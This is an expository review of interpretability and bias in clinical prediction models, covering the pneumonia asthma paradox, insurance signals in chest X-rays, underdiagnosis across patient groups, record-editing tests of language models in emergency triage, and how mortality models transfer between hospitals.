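Caruana and colleagues explain that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to the ICU, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. If a hospital used the rule that asthma predicts lower risk to decide whom to admit, it could send asthmatics home without the care that had made their risk low.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern. Its predictions came from about 600 numerical weights, so nobody could easily tell what it had learned. The team could have dealt with the asthma pattern by removing that feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also got intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

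The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but it had a single weight for asthma, which a person could set to zero or make positive.

This choice may have sacrificed less accuracy than it seemed to. Caruana and colleagues report that the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the 14,199 patients and much higher (0.86 versus 0.77) on a second dataset. The larger gap comes from the 2005 study, in which logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.828 with 1,200 training patients to 0.774 with 1,601. The researchers suggest that their method of selecting variables may have caused the drop. In the same study, a set of 35 readable rules had an AUC of 0.851, not significantly different from the network's 0.863.

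### A model made of curves

Ordinary logistic regression gives each numerical feature a straight line, so every extra year of age changes the risk score by the same amount. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which gives each feature a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). β₀ sets the baseline risk, and each f is the curve for one feature. The training program builds the curves from many small decision trees, which split patients at particular values, so a curve can contain sudden steps. The researchers repeated the training on 100 random samples of the data to see how much each curve varied.

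Anyone can follow a prediction by adding the heights of the curves. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. The age curve subtracts 0.27 for patients under 50 and adds 0.35 at age 86. If a patient's other curves add up to zero, the predicted risk is about 8% under age 50 and 14% at 86.

A second version adds terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. One term allows cancer to raise the predicted risk more for young patients than for old ones, which separate curves for age and cancer could not do.

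| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects earlier ones) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The readable models did at least as well as the two that are hard to read, though the differences are small. Doctors had divided measurements such as age into ranges for logistic regression. When the additive model with pairs used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of its advantage over logistic regression came from the finer detail in its curves.

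All five models might do worse in an emergency department. As Cooper and colleagues (1997) explain, the database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. If a patient's blood pressure collapsed on the second day, the models would use that reading, but a doctor deciding on admission would not have it.

### What the curves showed

The model associated asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain with a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with lung disease or chest pain, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds a history of heart disease to the list.

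The chest pain result may have a different explanation. The 2015 paper calls the feature "history of chest pain", which suggests heart trouble, but the 1997 paper lists it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain when breathing that pneumonia can cause. Patients with this pain may have gone to hospital sooner, or those who reported it may have been more alert than those who didn't.

Other curves showed problems with how the data were stored. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, was recorded as zero for most patients. A zero meant either that the result was normal or that nobody had measured it, and the model predicted a low risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked well. The Boston study of test orders found similar patterns.

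Heart rate was stored as zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120. According to the 1997 paper, the database used zero both for normal findings and for findings missing from the chart. If a hospital connected the model to bedside monitors, a healthy heart rate of 80 would fall in a range where the model had no training patients, between very slow and very fast rates that both indicate high risk. Testing on held-back patients could not reveal this problem, because their normal heart rates were also stored as zero.

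The same convention applied to asthma, so "no asthma" included patients whose charts did not mention it. If staff recorded asthma less often for patients who were dying, that coding bias could also have made asthma look protective.

### Whether better care explains the asthma result

The explanation is medically plausible because doctors have good reason to worry about pneumonia in someone whose airways are already prone to narrowing. Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and the North Carolina Medical Journal gives the same explanation in its introduction to an interview with him. Early arrival and intensive treatment would both be mediators between asthma and survival, because asthma leads to both.

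Neither part of the explanation could be tested with the 14,199 records, because none of the 46 features describes treatment, ICU admission or the delay before arrival. Caruana and colleagues also report no figures for how often asthmatics went to the ICU. The project's second dataset recorded ICU admission and might have shown whether asthmatics went there more often, but the 2005 paper does not report this comparison.

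Selection is another possible explanation, because the database contained only hospital inpatients. Suppose asthma has no effect on survival, half of all pneumonia cases are mild, and 2% of patients with mild cases and 14% of those with severe cases die. If doctors admit every asthmatic as a precaution, 8% of asthmatic inpatients die. Among patients without asthma, if doctors admit all the severe cases but only half of the mild ones, 10% of inpatients die. Asthma then looks protective, even though asthmatics get no better treatment. The model adjusts for recorded signs of severity, which would reduce this distortion but probably not eliminate it.

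Signs of severity could also mean something different in asthmatics. Their fast breathing may come from an asthma attack, which doctors can often relieve quickly, rather than from badly infected lungs. An asthmatic could then have a better chance of survival than another patient with the same breathing rate.

If intensive care saved the asthmatics, sending them home could kill some of them, but if many had mild pneumonia, some could safely have stayed at home. Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. That may be true, but the database cannot show it because it includes no patients treated at home. The asthma result is strong evidence that nobody should use such a model for admissions without checking what it has learned, but weak evidence about how dangerous asthma itself is.

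More data from the same hospitals might not help. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana uses the example of a hospital whose policy is to give aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease. If staff always follow the policy, the data contain no untreated patients, so no model can learn from the data what would happen without aspirin.

### How a treatment threshold can appear in a risk curve

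Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. Suppose that, without treatment, the risk of death rises steadily from 10% at a urea level of 30 to 20% at 70. If doctors start a treatment at 50 and it prevents a third of deaths, the risk is almost 15% just below 50 and 10% just above it, then rises to only 13.3% at 70.

An accurate model would learn the sudden drop and, paradoxically, that patients with a level of 70 die less often than those with a level of 49. A hospital that chose whom to treat from this curve would give priority to the wrong patients. But patients just above and just below 50 are nearly alike, so the drop estimates the benefit of the treatment, much as the study of patients around their 65th birthdays estimated the effect of Medicare. The drop also suggests that doctors should consider starting the treatment at levels below 50. These conclusions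 hold only if nothing else changes at 50.

The pneumonia model's age curve has small upward jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care early. Insurance is an unlikely reason, because Medicare starts at 65 and Card and colleagues found that deaths among emergency patients fell at that age. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but the estimates at those ages are less certain and the jump could be due to chance.

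The researchers propose retraining the model on other samples to see whether the second jump persists. This would help rule out chance but would not identify the cause, because the data do not include treatment. The choice of method also affects whether such jumps are visible. When they fitted smoother curves to the same data, much of the detail in the age curve disappeared.

### Repairing a curve and the limits of doing so

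A developer can repair the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a curve does not change the average risk score, because the training program shifts each curve so that its average across patients is zero.

Caruana advises developers to keep a suspect feature during training and edit its curve afterwards. Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma, that better care lowers their risk score by 0.4, and that wheezing has no effect on survival. Wheezing occurs in 80% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients. If the model includes both features, the asthma curve can account for the whole reduction, and deleting that curve after training removes the bias. If the developer instead deletes the asthma column before training, wheezing becomes a proxy for asthma, and the model subtracts about 0.18 from the score of everyone who wheezes. The bias is then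 harder to notice and also affects patients who wheeze but don't have asthma.

Editing the asthma curve after training works this well only if that curve contains the whole effect. If some patients have unrecorded asthma, part of the effect will remain in the curve for wheezing. Training can also divide an effect among related features, so deleting one curve may leave part of it in the others.

In the pneumonia data, one of the 46 features counts how many of ten illnesses a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. A patient with asthma has a higher count than an otherwise identical patient without it, and the model predicts a lower risk for patients with a count of zero. If the asthma curve lowers the score by 0.3 and a count of one instead of zero raises it by 0.1, asthma lowers the score by only 0.2 in total, so someone who looks at the asthma curve alone would overestimate the reduction.

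The data also can't show how high a redrawn curve for asthma should be. Deleting the curve assumes that asthma makes no difference once the other features are known, while redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk requires an estimate from doctors or another study. Testing the model on held-back patients can't show which choice is right, because the asthmatics among them got the same care as those in the training data. A model that correctly estimated their risk without that care would appear to overestimate their risk.

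A more serious limitation is that people mainly notice curves that contradict their expectations. If treatment prevents half the deaths that very low blood pressure would otherwise cause, the curve still shows a higher risk at low blood pressure. This looks reasonable to a doctor, but it greatly understates the danger of leaving the patient untreated.

Large models also have too many terms for anyone to check carefully. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 4,456 terms, to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They recommend looking at the terms that matter most for each patient. One pattern again involved the care patients received, with a few recent outpatient visits raising the predicted risk but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowering it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week.

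### When the unrepaired model is right

Caruana says the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for health insurers but not for hospital admissions. An insurer or hospital may want to forecast pneumonia deaths under current care. Suppose a hospital admits 100 asthmatics with pneumonia and 6 die. If a developer had raised these patients' average predicted risk to 15% to reflect the danger of home treatment, the model would have forecast 15 deaths. The original asthma curve is more accurate for this purpose, and the dispute over whether prediction needs causal reasoning matters little here as long as care stays the same.

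Using the model to decide whom to admit changes the care patients receive. Cooper and colleagues (1997) state that this use assumes a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but patients with asthma are a likely exception.

The 2005 study made a similar assumption about "dire outcomes", which it defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or ICU admission for an emergency such as respiratory failure. The neural network selected 394 of the 686 test patients for home treatment, and 5 of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Among the 280 patients whom doctors treated at home, 5 (1.8%) did. But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital. If home treatment had led to two more dire outcomes among those 132, the network's rate would also have been 1.8%.

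Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would test the assumption, but Cooper and colleagues (1997) considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. They proposed randomizing doctors instead, so that only some could see the model's predictions. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This is encouraging evidence for using a model to advise doctors, who can still admit an asthmatic it rates as low risk, but it does not show that a model could safely make the decision alone.

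## Tests of whether models detect or respond to social status

A single curve shows what the pneumonia model learned about asthma. A neural network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays has no such curve for insurance, because insurance is not one of its inputs. It could still respond to a patient's circumstances if those circumstances leave traces in the image. Researchers have tested for such traces by training networks to predict insurance from X-rays alone. Language models work with written records, so researchers can test them more directly by changing one social detail and checking whether the model's advice changes.

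### Predicting insurance from X-rays labelled normal

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, used two public collections of X-rays, one from the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC-IV and the other, CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital in California. They kept only frontal images of patients under 65 that were labeled "no finding" and showed no tubes or other devices, which left 36,255 images from Boston and 6,261 from Stanford. They trained three types of neural network on 80% of the images to distinguish private from public insurance (Medicare or Medicaid), and tested them on 3,628 Boston images and 615 Stanford images from other patients.

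| Data | AUC of DenseNet121 | AUC of SwinV2 | AUC of MedMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Stanford | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Boston, trained on White patients only | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Stanford, trained on White patients only | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Boston, random insurance labels | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

An AUC of 0.70 is better than guessing, since the margin of error for a test set of this size is about 0.02. But it is far too low to identify an individual patient's insurer. Networks detect race much more reliably, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98 in *Reading Race* (2021).

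The random-label control tests for errors in the procedure. If test images had leaked into the training data, for example, the networks might have scored above 0.5 even with meaningless labels. The control does not identify the real signal. If publicly insured patients more often had their X-rays on an older machine, random labels would remove the link between machine and insurance label too.

Race alone does not seem to explain the signal. In the Boston training data, patients with private insurance accounted for 43.5% of the images from White patients and 27.1% of those from Black patients. A network that recognized race perfectly would reach an AUC of only about 0.58 from these differences. Chen and colleagues found almost the same AUCs in Boston when they trained only on White patients. At Stanford, the best network's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.65 under the same restriction, which is within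 the margin of error. When they used age, race and sex to predict insurance without any image, the best of five standard models had an AUC of only 0.59.

Age is harder to rule out, because the researchers sorted patients into three broad bands and a network may estimate age more precisely than that. Among patients aged 50 to 64, for example, the older ones are more likely to have a disability that qualifies them for Medicare.

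To locate the signal, Chen and colleagues divided each image into nine squares and retrained MedMamba with some blacked out. Removing one square barely changed performance, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.67. Keeping only one square gave AUCs from 0.59 for the bottom right to 0.64 for the top left. Much of the information is therefore present in several parts of the image at once, with somewhat more in the upper two-thirds.

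### An earlier test that included older patients

Ridley reports in *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* that Adleberg and colleagues had already tried to predict insurance from X-rays. They trained networks on 55,174 Boston images and tested them on images from a New York hospital system. The AUC was 0.675 for insurance, compared with 0.997 for sex, 0.892 for age group and 0.832 for ethnicity.

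Chen and colleagues criticize this study for including patients over 65, almost all of whom have public insurance. A network that estimated only age could have identified many Medicare patients. The earlier study also included X-rays that showed disease, which may be more common in one insurance group than another. The New York test of insurance used only 150 images, so its margin of error was nearly 0.09.

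The earlier study had one advantage over Chen and colleagues, who trained and tested separately within each collection, because it tested the insurance network in another city. A signal from patients' bodies should still work there, but one from a single hospital's machines probably would not. The New York result can't show which kind of signal the network used, because age is also visible in X-rays everywhere, but testing the Boston network on Stanford patients under 65 would be informative.

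Adleberg and colleagues suggested using such networks to fill in missing demographic data. This could work for sex, but insurance status predicted with an AUC of 0.675 would often be wrong, and insurance is already a weak proxy for income.

### What the networks may be detecting

Chen and colleagues think the signal probably comes mainly from the body. Nutrition, long-term stress and poor access to care could affect bone density, soft tissue and blood vessels. Body composition is a plausible source because "no finding" means only that a patient has none of a fixed list of problems, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and the list does not include body weight.

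Unrecorded illness could also explain the result. The public group included Medicare patients, who at this age usually have a serious illness or disability, and some may have had thin bones or hardened arteries that no label covered. The network would then be detecting the illness that qualified them for insurance rather than their poverty. Comparing only Medicaid with private insurance would reduce this problem, though some people also qualify for Medicaid through disability.

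The third possibility is that the network detected differences in equipment or positioning. The study included X-rays taken from back to front, usually of patients who can stand, and from front to back, often with a portable machine at the bedside. If publicly insured patients had more bedside X-rays, a network could learn the difference. X-rays also often have a metal left or right marker in a corner, and its style can vary between technicians. The good result for the top-left square may therefore not depend on the patient's body.

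Chen and colleagues consider differences between institutions a less likely explanation, because the results were strongest in the Boston data, which come from a single hospital. This argument is weak because one hospital can have many machines and take X-rays in several places. The Boston collection was also almost six times as large, which the researchers give as a likely reason for its higher AUCs. Repeating the experiment with X-rays taken in one view on one machine would be a better test.

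### Why detecting insurance does not show that a diagnosis depends on it

Chen and colleagues trained their networks to predict insurance rather than to diagnose disease. They acknowledge that they did not show that insurance information biases diagnosis, but they think it reasonable to assume that it does. A trait can be easy to detect without affecting a diagnosis. For instance, a network trained to detect a collapsed lung may produce internal features that differ between men and women but give them no weight in its answer. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) therefore treats the link between detecting patients' characteristics and unequal diagnosis as a question for further research.

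An invented example shows how a diagnostic network could learn to use such a signal. Half of the ill patients in each insurance group have obvious signs on their X-rays and half have only a faint shadow. A fifth of healthy patients also have a faint shadow.

| | Private insurance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, obvious signs | 200 | 100 |
| Ill, faint shadow | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy, faint shadow | 120 | 160 |
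| Healthy, clear image | 480 | 640 |
| **Risk of illness with a faint shadow** | **62.5%** | **38.5%** |

Suppose a model reports disease when the estimated risk is above 50%. If it can't distinguish the two insurance groups, it estimates a 51.7% risk for everyone with a faint shadow and reports disease in all of them. It misses no ill patients but raises 280 false alarms. If it can detect insurance, it clears Medicaid patients with faint shadows and misses 100 of the 200 Medicaid patients who are ill. Its total errors still fall to 220, so training for accuracy would favour this model. The AUC within each group would be 0.95 in both cases, so it would not reveal the missed diagnoses.

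Real networks detect insurance much less well than this, so any such effect should be smaller. To measure it, researchers have to change how strongly a diagnostic network encodes a trait and check whether the network's errors change. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) attributes one such method, shortcut testing, to Brown and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not apply a method of this kind to insurance.

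### Missed disease among Medicaid patients

Other researchers have compared diagnostic errors directly. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on 298,137 Boston X-rays and tested them on 36,421 others. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as

P(model predicts "no finding" | the X-ray's label includes a disease)

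The network missed disease more often in Medicaid patients than in those in the "Other" insurance category, which at the time combined private insurance with no insurance. The researchers left out Medicare because age confounds the comparison. Groups with more missed disease, including Black, Hispanic and female patients, also tended to have fewer false alarms. This pattern suggests that the network gave these groups lower disease scores overall, since lower accuracy alone would have produced more errors of both kinds.

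This result does not show that the networks used insurance. Age could also explain it, because patients under 20 also had a high underdiagnosis rate and Medicaid patients may have been younger than those in the "Other" group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split Medicaid patients by age, but this does not compare them with privately insured patients of the same age. Age gaps in underdiagnosis can be large. In a later test of a model that combines images and text, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

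Another weakness is that software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a disease the radiologist overlooked counts as absent. If radiologists overlook more disease in Medicaid patients, the network can learn to do the same, and the test won't count those missed cases as errors. The true gap could then be larger than the measured one. The software could also make more mistakes with one group's reports, which might distort the measured gap in either direction.

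Later work on race helps explain how such gaps arise. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models in the Boston and Stanford data and found no significant race difference in AUC within either hospital. But when every patient had the same threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital, where the median gap was 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease, and in 54 models at the other, where it was 6. The models therefore ranked patients about equally well within each group but gave some groups higher scores. They also describe work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for the two X-ray views. Part of that gap may therefore have come from how staff took the images.

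*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) again examined missed diagnoses across insurance groups, this time for 13 rare findings in 78,946 Boston test images. With ordinary thresholds, one of the models missed 86.6% of rare findings overall and 90.2% in the insurance group with the highest miss rate. Lower thresholds reduced these figures to 74.1% and 81.9%, but the model then reported about three times as many rare findings (19.3 per 100 X-rays instead of 6.4), most of which would be false alarms.

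The model missed most rare findings in every group, which is a larger problem than the extra misses in the worst insurance group. Some of that excess is probably chance, because some of the 13 findings had only about 50 cases, and whichever group does worst in a test will look worse than average even if the model is equally accurate for all groups. The difference between the worst group and the overall rate also grew from 3.6 to 7.8 percentage points when the thresholds changed, so thresholds that detect more disease in every group can still widen the gap between groups.

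Hospitals could set a separate threshold for each insurance group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that this could equalize underdiagnosis but could also produce large differences in false alarms, and small groups provide too little data for a reliable threshold. The hospital would also need to know the patient's insurer at the time of the X-ray. If a patient enrolled in Medicaid two days later, the same image could get a different result.

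### Changing one social detail in a written record

An experimenter can change the insurer in a written record by editing a few words and leaving the rest alone, then give a language model both versions of the case and compare its answers. This cannot be done with an X-ray, because nobody knows which parts of the image indicate the patient's insurer.

In a 2025 study, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social descriptions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The results appear in a review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. All nine models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients described as having a high income than for those with a low or middle income. The models directed patients described as homeless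 more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. The largest reported effect was for some LGBTQIA+ groups, for whom the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as for others.

These differences must come from the descriptions, because the clinical facts were the same, but it is less clear whether they are harmful. With so many outputs, even a tiny difference in imaging would be statistically significant. An unnecessary scan for a rich patient is also a different problem from a missing scan for a poor one, and a patient with nowhere to recover may have a good reason to get care sooner. The cases had no correct answers to judge the recommendations against. The researchers plan to simulate longer clinical conversations and to pilot models in hospitals, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*.

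The effects of insurance and income also depend on the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese language models and found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance affected their answers more often than education did. One of the three, Qwen, suggested transfers more often for uninsured patients.

### A triage experiment with known outcomes

Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas tested three open-source language models on records of real patients with known outcomes. The records came from emergency departments at Stanford and at the Boston hospital whose data make up MIMIC-IV. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked the models which patient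 was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With clinical information alone, all three models chose correctly well over half the time.

Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the researchers then added 18 kinds of detail to the records and ran 221,556 comparisons.

| Detail in the record | Effect on the choice of patient |
|---|---|
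| Frequent emergency visits | Shifted priority away from the patient who deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
| Psychiatric emergencies in the past | The same kind of shift in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatizing instead of neutral wording | 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm |
| Insurance, race or language | No consistent harmful shift |

The first two figures are the highest among the models and hospitals, so typical effects were smaller. The result for insurance is reassuring, but "no consistent harmful shift" could still mean that one model gives uninsured patients lower priority while another gives them higher priority. Jarrett recommends testing each model against real outcomes before a hospital uses it, because the results varied so much.

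This finding is compatible with the income effect in the study by Omar and colleagues, because a model could ignore wealth when deciding which of two people is sicker but respond to it when deciding whether to recommend a scan.

Some of the harmful shifts could be noise. Suppose a model chooses correctly in 70% of pairs and any added sentence, even one about the weather, reverses 5% of its answers at random. The sentence would then make 3.5% of choices worse and 1.5% better. An experiment therefore needs control edits that add or change words without adding social information. The lack of a consistent shift for insurance and race partly serves as such a control, since it suggests that added words alone do not explain the effect of frequent visits. *The Medium is the Message*, by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, examines how clinically irrelevant features of a text affect the treatment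 that language models recommend.

Comparing neutral with stigmatizing wording controls better for the effect of added text, because both versions add a detail. But the wordings also differ in their facts. One pair in the study was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day has different medical risks from one on stable treatment, so a model may be right to treat them differently. Similarly, "17 visits in the past 12 months" gives the number of visits, while "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" does not. Some of the 1.4 to 7.1 points may reflect these facts instead of stigma.

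### What an edited record can and cannot show

Let f be a model's predicted risk and x everything in a record except insurance. An edited record measures

f(x, Self-pay) − f(x, Private)

Because x is the same in both terms, no hidden confounder can produce the difference. In ordinary use, by contrast, a model might give uninsured patients higher risks because they have higher creatinine or arrive later. Editing a record is in effect a randomized experiment on the model, and it can easily be repeated thousands of times.

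The experiment does not test the other ways in which social status enters a record. The creatinine model from Hospital A has no insurance input, so changing the insurer would never change its prediction and it would pass the test, even though it underestimated the risk of uninsured patients. An uninsured patient may also have no earlier clinic measurements, fewer diagnosis codes and a longer delay before arrival. Changing "Private" to "Self-pay" in an insured patient's record leaves those entries unchanged and can create a combination that rarely occurs.

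A model that ignores insurance can underestimate uninsured patients' risk, so its answer should sometimes change when a patient's status is edited to uninsured. A higher risk forecast after that edit might be more accurate, but a refusal to recommend a scan would be hard to defend.

Testing against outcomes, as Jarrett and colleagues did, helps to distinguish useful responses from harmful ones, but their experiment could show only the harm from giving frequent visitors lower priority, because the researchers added the label to a patient who did deteriorate. Suppose that, among patients with similar severity on arrival, 5% of frequent visitors and 10% of others deteriorate. Across a whole emergency department, a model that gave frequent visitors lower priority would then be right more often than wrong, although a frequent visitor who is deteriorating needs care as urgently as anyone else.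 The 9.4% therefore does not estimate how many patients such a model would harm in practice, which would also depend on how often the label occurs, who carries it and whether nurses follow the model's advice.

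## Models tested in other hospitals or given social data

Editing a patient's record shows how a model responds to one detail. A hospital that wants to adopt a model from elsewhere also needs to know whether the predictions will hold for its own patients, who may differ in income, earlier illness and when they arrive. Researchers can check this by testing a model on another hospital's patients. They can also add some of the missing social data to see whether the predictions improve.

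### Mortality models moved between US hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used 70,126 ICU stays from 179 US hospitals in one remote-monitoring programme. To test between individual hospitals, they used the ten with the most stays. They took 1,631 patients from one hospital, trained a model on 90% of them and checked it on the rest, then tested it on 1,631 patients from another hospital. They repeated this with 100 random samples for each pair. The model was a logistic regression with 14 inputs from the first 24 hours: age, whether the patient came for planned surgery, and 12 vital signs and laboratory results. They also pooled hospitals into four regions and ran tests with 5,000 patients from each.

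| Measure | Between hospitals: median (middle half of results) | Between regions: median (middle half of results) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the new site | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.83) | 0.80 (0.80 to 0.81) |
| Change in AUC from the training site | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope at the new site | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Gap in missed deaths between racial groups | 9 percentage points (5 to 17) | 4 percentage points (2 to 7) |

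A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.85 and no other error, about 7.5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% would die, as would about 77% of those with a predicted risk of 80%.

The typical loss was modest, but some models did badly at other hospitals. The model from the largest hospital, which had unusually low mortality, lost a median of 0.087 in AUC when tested elsewhere. Other models improved. Some of this variation is chance, because the check at the training hospital used only about 163 patients, of whom perhaps 6 to 15 died. Small training sets also produce predictions that are too extreme, even at the training hospital. The regional models did better, but they had three times as much training data as well as more hospitals, so it is unclear how much each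 of these helped.

The racial gaps need even more caution. Singh and colleagues compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients with everyone else, and counted a death as missed if the predicted risk was below the new hospital's mortality rate. Neither group was consistently worse off. Suppose 6% of 1,631 patients die, a fifth of the deaths are in the minority group, and a model misses a quarter of deaths in both groups. With about 20 deaths in the minority group and 78 among everyone else, chance alone would produce a median gap of about 7 percentage points. With 5,000 patients, it would produce a gap of about 4 points, the same as the gap between regions. The study therefore gives little evidence that moving a model to a new hospital creates racial gaps, but Singh and colleagues are right to recommend checking each group separately, because a model with a good overall AUC can still have such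 gaps.

To look for causes, the researchers compared the datasets and found significant differences between every pair of hospitals. They then used a causal discovery algorithm, which infers possible causal links between variables from their associations and allows for unrecorded confounders. It linked the hospital directly to age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory results. Region, number of beds and teaching status only partly explained these links. Race was directly linked to nine clinical features, four of which were also directly linked to the hospital. The researchers therefore suspect that what a model learns about a racial group in one hospital may not hold in another.

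These links describe the data and do not establish why models lost accuracy. How much two datasets differed was only weakly related to how much performance fell. The database also has no data on hospitals' workloads and budgets or the social conditions of the people they serve. If poverty or late arrival caused part of the change, the algorithm could at most have indicated that something was missing.

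Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used the same database and were more optimistic. They found that a single model trained across many hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data. This is compatible with the later study, where most of the poor transfers involved models trained at a single hospital. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) suggests that adding hospitals to the training data raises the chance that one of them resembles the hospital where the model is used next. But a pooled model still learns an average association. If an unrecorded factor is common in one hospital and rare in another, that average can be too weak for the first and too strong for the second, even when the AUC is acceptable in both.

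### A diabetes model moved from the suburbs to Chicago

*Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (2026) involves a larger change in population. The researchers took a neural network from their earlier study, trained on mostly suburban patients, and tested it at a university medical center in Chicago.

| | Original patients | Chicago patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 153,168 | 39,908 |
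| Non-Hispanic White | 75% | 14% |
| Average age | 56 | 46.5 |
| Median neighborhood deprivation score | 18 | 80 |
| Diabetes at the time of the X-ray | 19% | 26% |
| AUC for existing diabetes | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| AUC for a new diagnosis within three years | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The network kept most of its accuracy in detecting existing diabetes. In the earlier study, its AUC on outside patients was 0.77, so the fall in Chicago may have little to do with race or poverty. The network relies heavily on fat in the middle of the chest, a physical sign of diabetes risk that should transfer to another hospital better than a habit of ordering tests at 4 am would.

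In Chicago the AUC was 0.79 for Black, 0.82 for Latino, 0.83 for White and 0.87 for Asian patients. The calibration slope was close to 1 for White, 0.94 for Black, 1.08 for Latino and 1.26 for Asian patients. A slope above 1 means predictions are not extreme enough, so the model probably underestimated the risk of high-risk Asian patients. The slope does not measure whether the average prediction in each group was right.

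The researchers counted patients as having diabetes only if they had a diagnosis code, a high blood sugar result or a prescription for a diabetes drug. If the network detected diabetes that no doctor had found, they counted it as a false alarm. The Oregon lottery showed that insurance increases diagnoses of diabetes, so these labelling errors are probably more common among people with poor access to care. They could also help explain why AUC fell more for new diagnoses, some of which were presumably old cases that doctors found late. The Chicago patients were also younger, and the researchers could not separate these explanations. Differences in access to care can therefore lower a model's AUC at a new hospital by affecting the labels, even if the network detects diabetes equally well in both places.

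### Methods that look for stable predictors

Some training methods are designed to find associations that hold in every hospital. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) outlines three. Invariant risk minimization seeks a representation of patients for which the same final prediction rule is best in every hospital. VREx penalizes a model if its error varies between hospitals. GroupDRO gives more weight during training to the hospital with the largest error.

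Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, report that earlier large comparisons of such methods had mixed or negative results, with many failing to beat simple alternatives, including on ICU data. They tested another method on 400,000 patients from nine ICU databases in the United States, Europe and China. Anchor regression chooses the model that minimizes

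Σ (y − ŷ)² + (γ − 1) × Σₑ nₑ × (average error in hospital e)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the prediction, and nₑ is the number of observations from hospital e, although each "hospital" in this study was a whole database. If γ is 1, the second part disappears and the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes a model that predicts too high on average in one database and too low in another, which happens when the frequency of a hidden confounder varies between databases.

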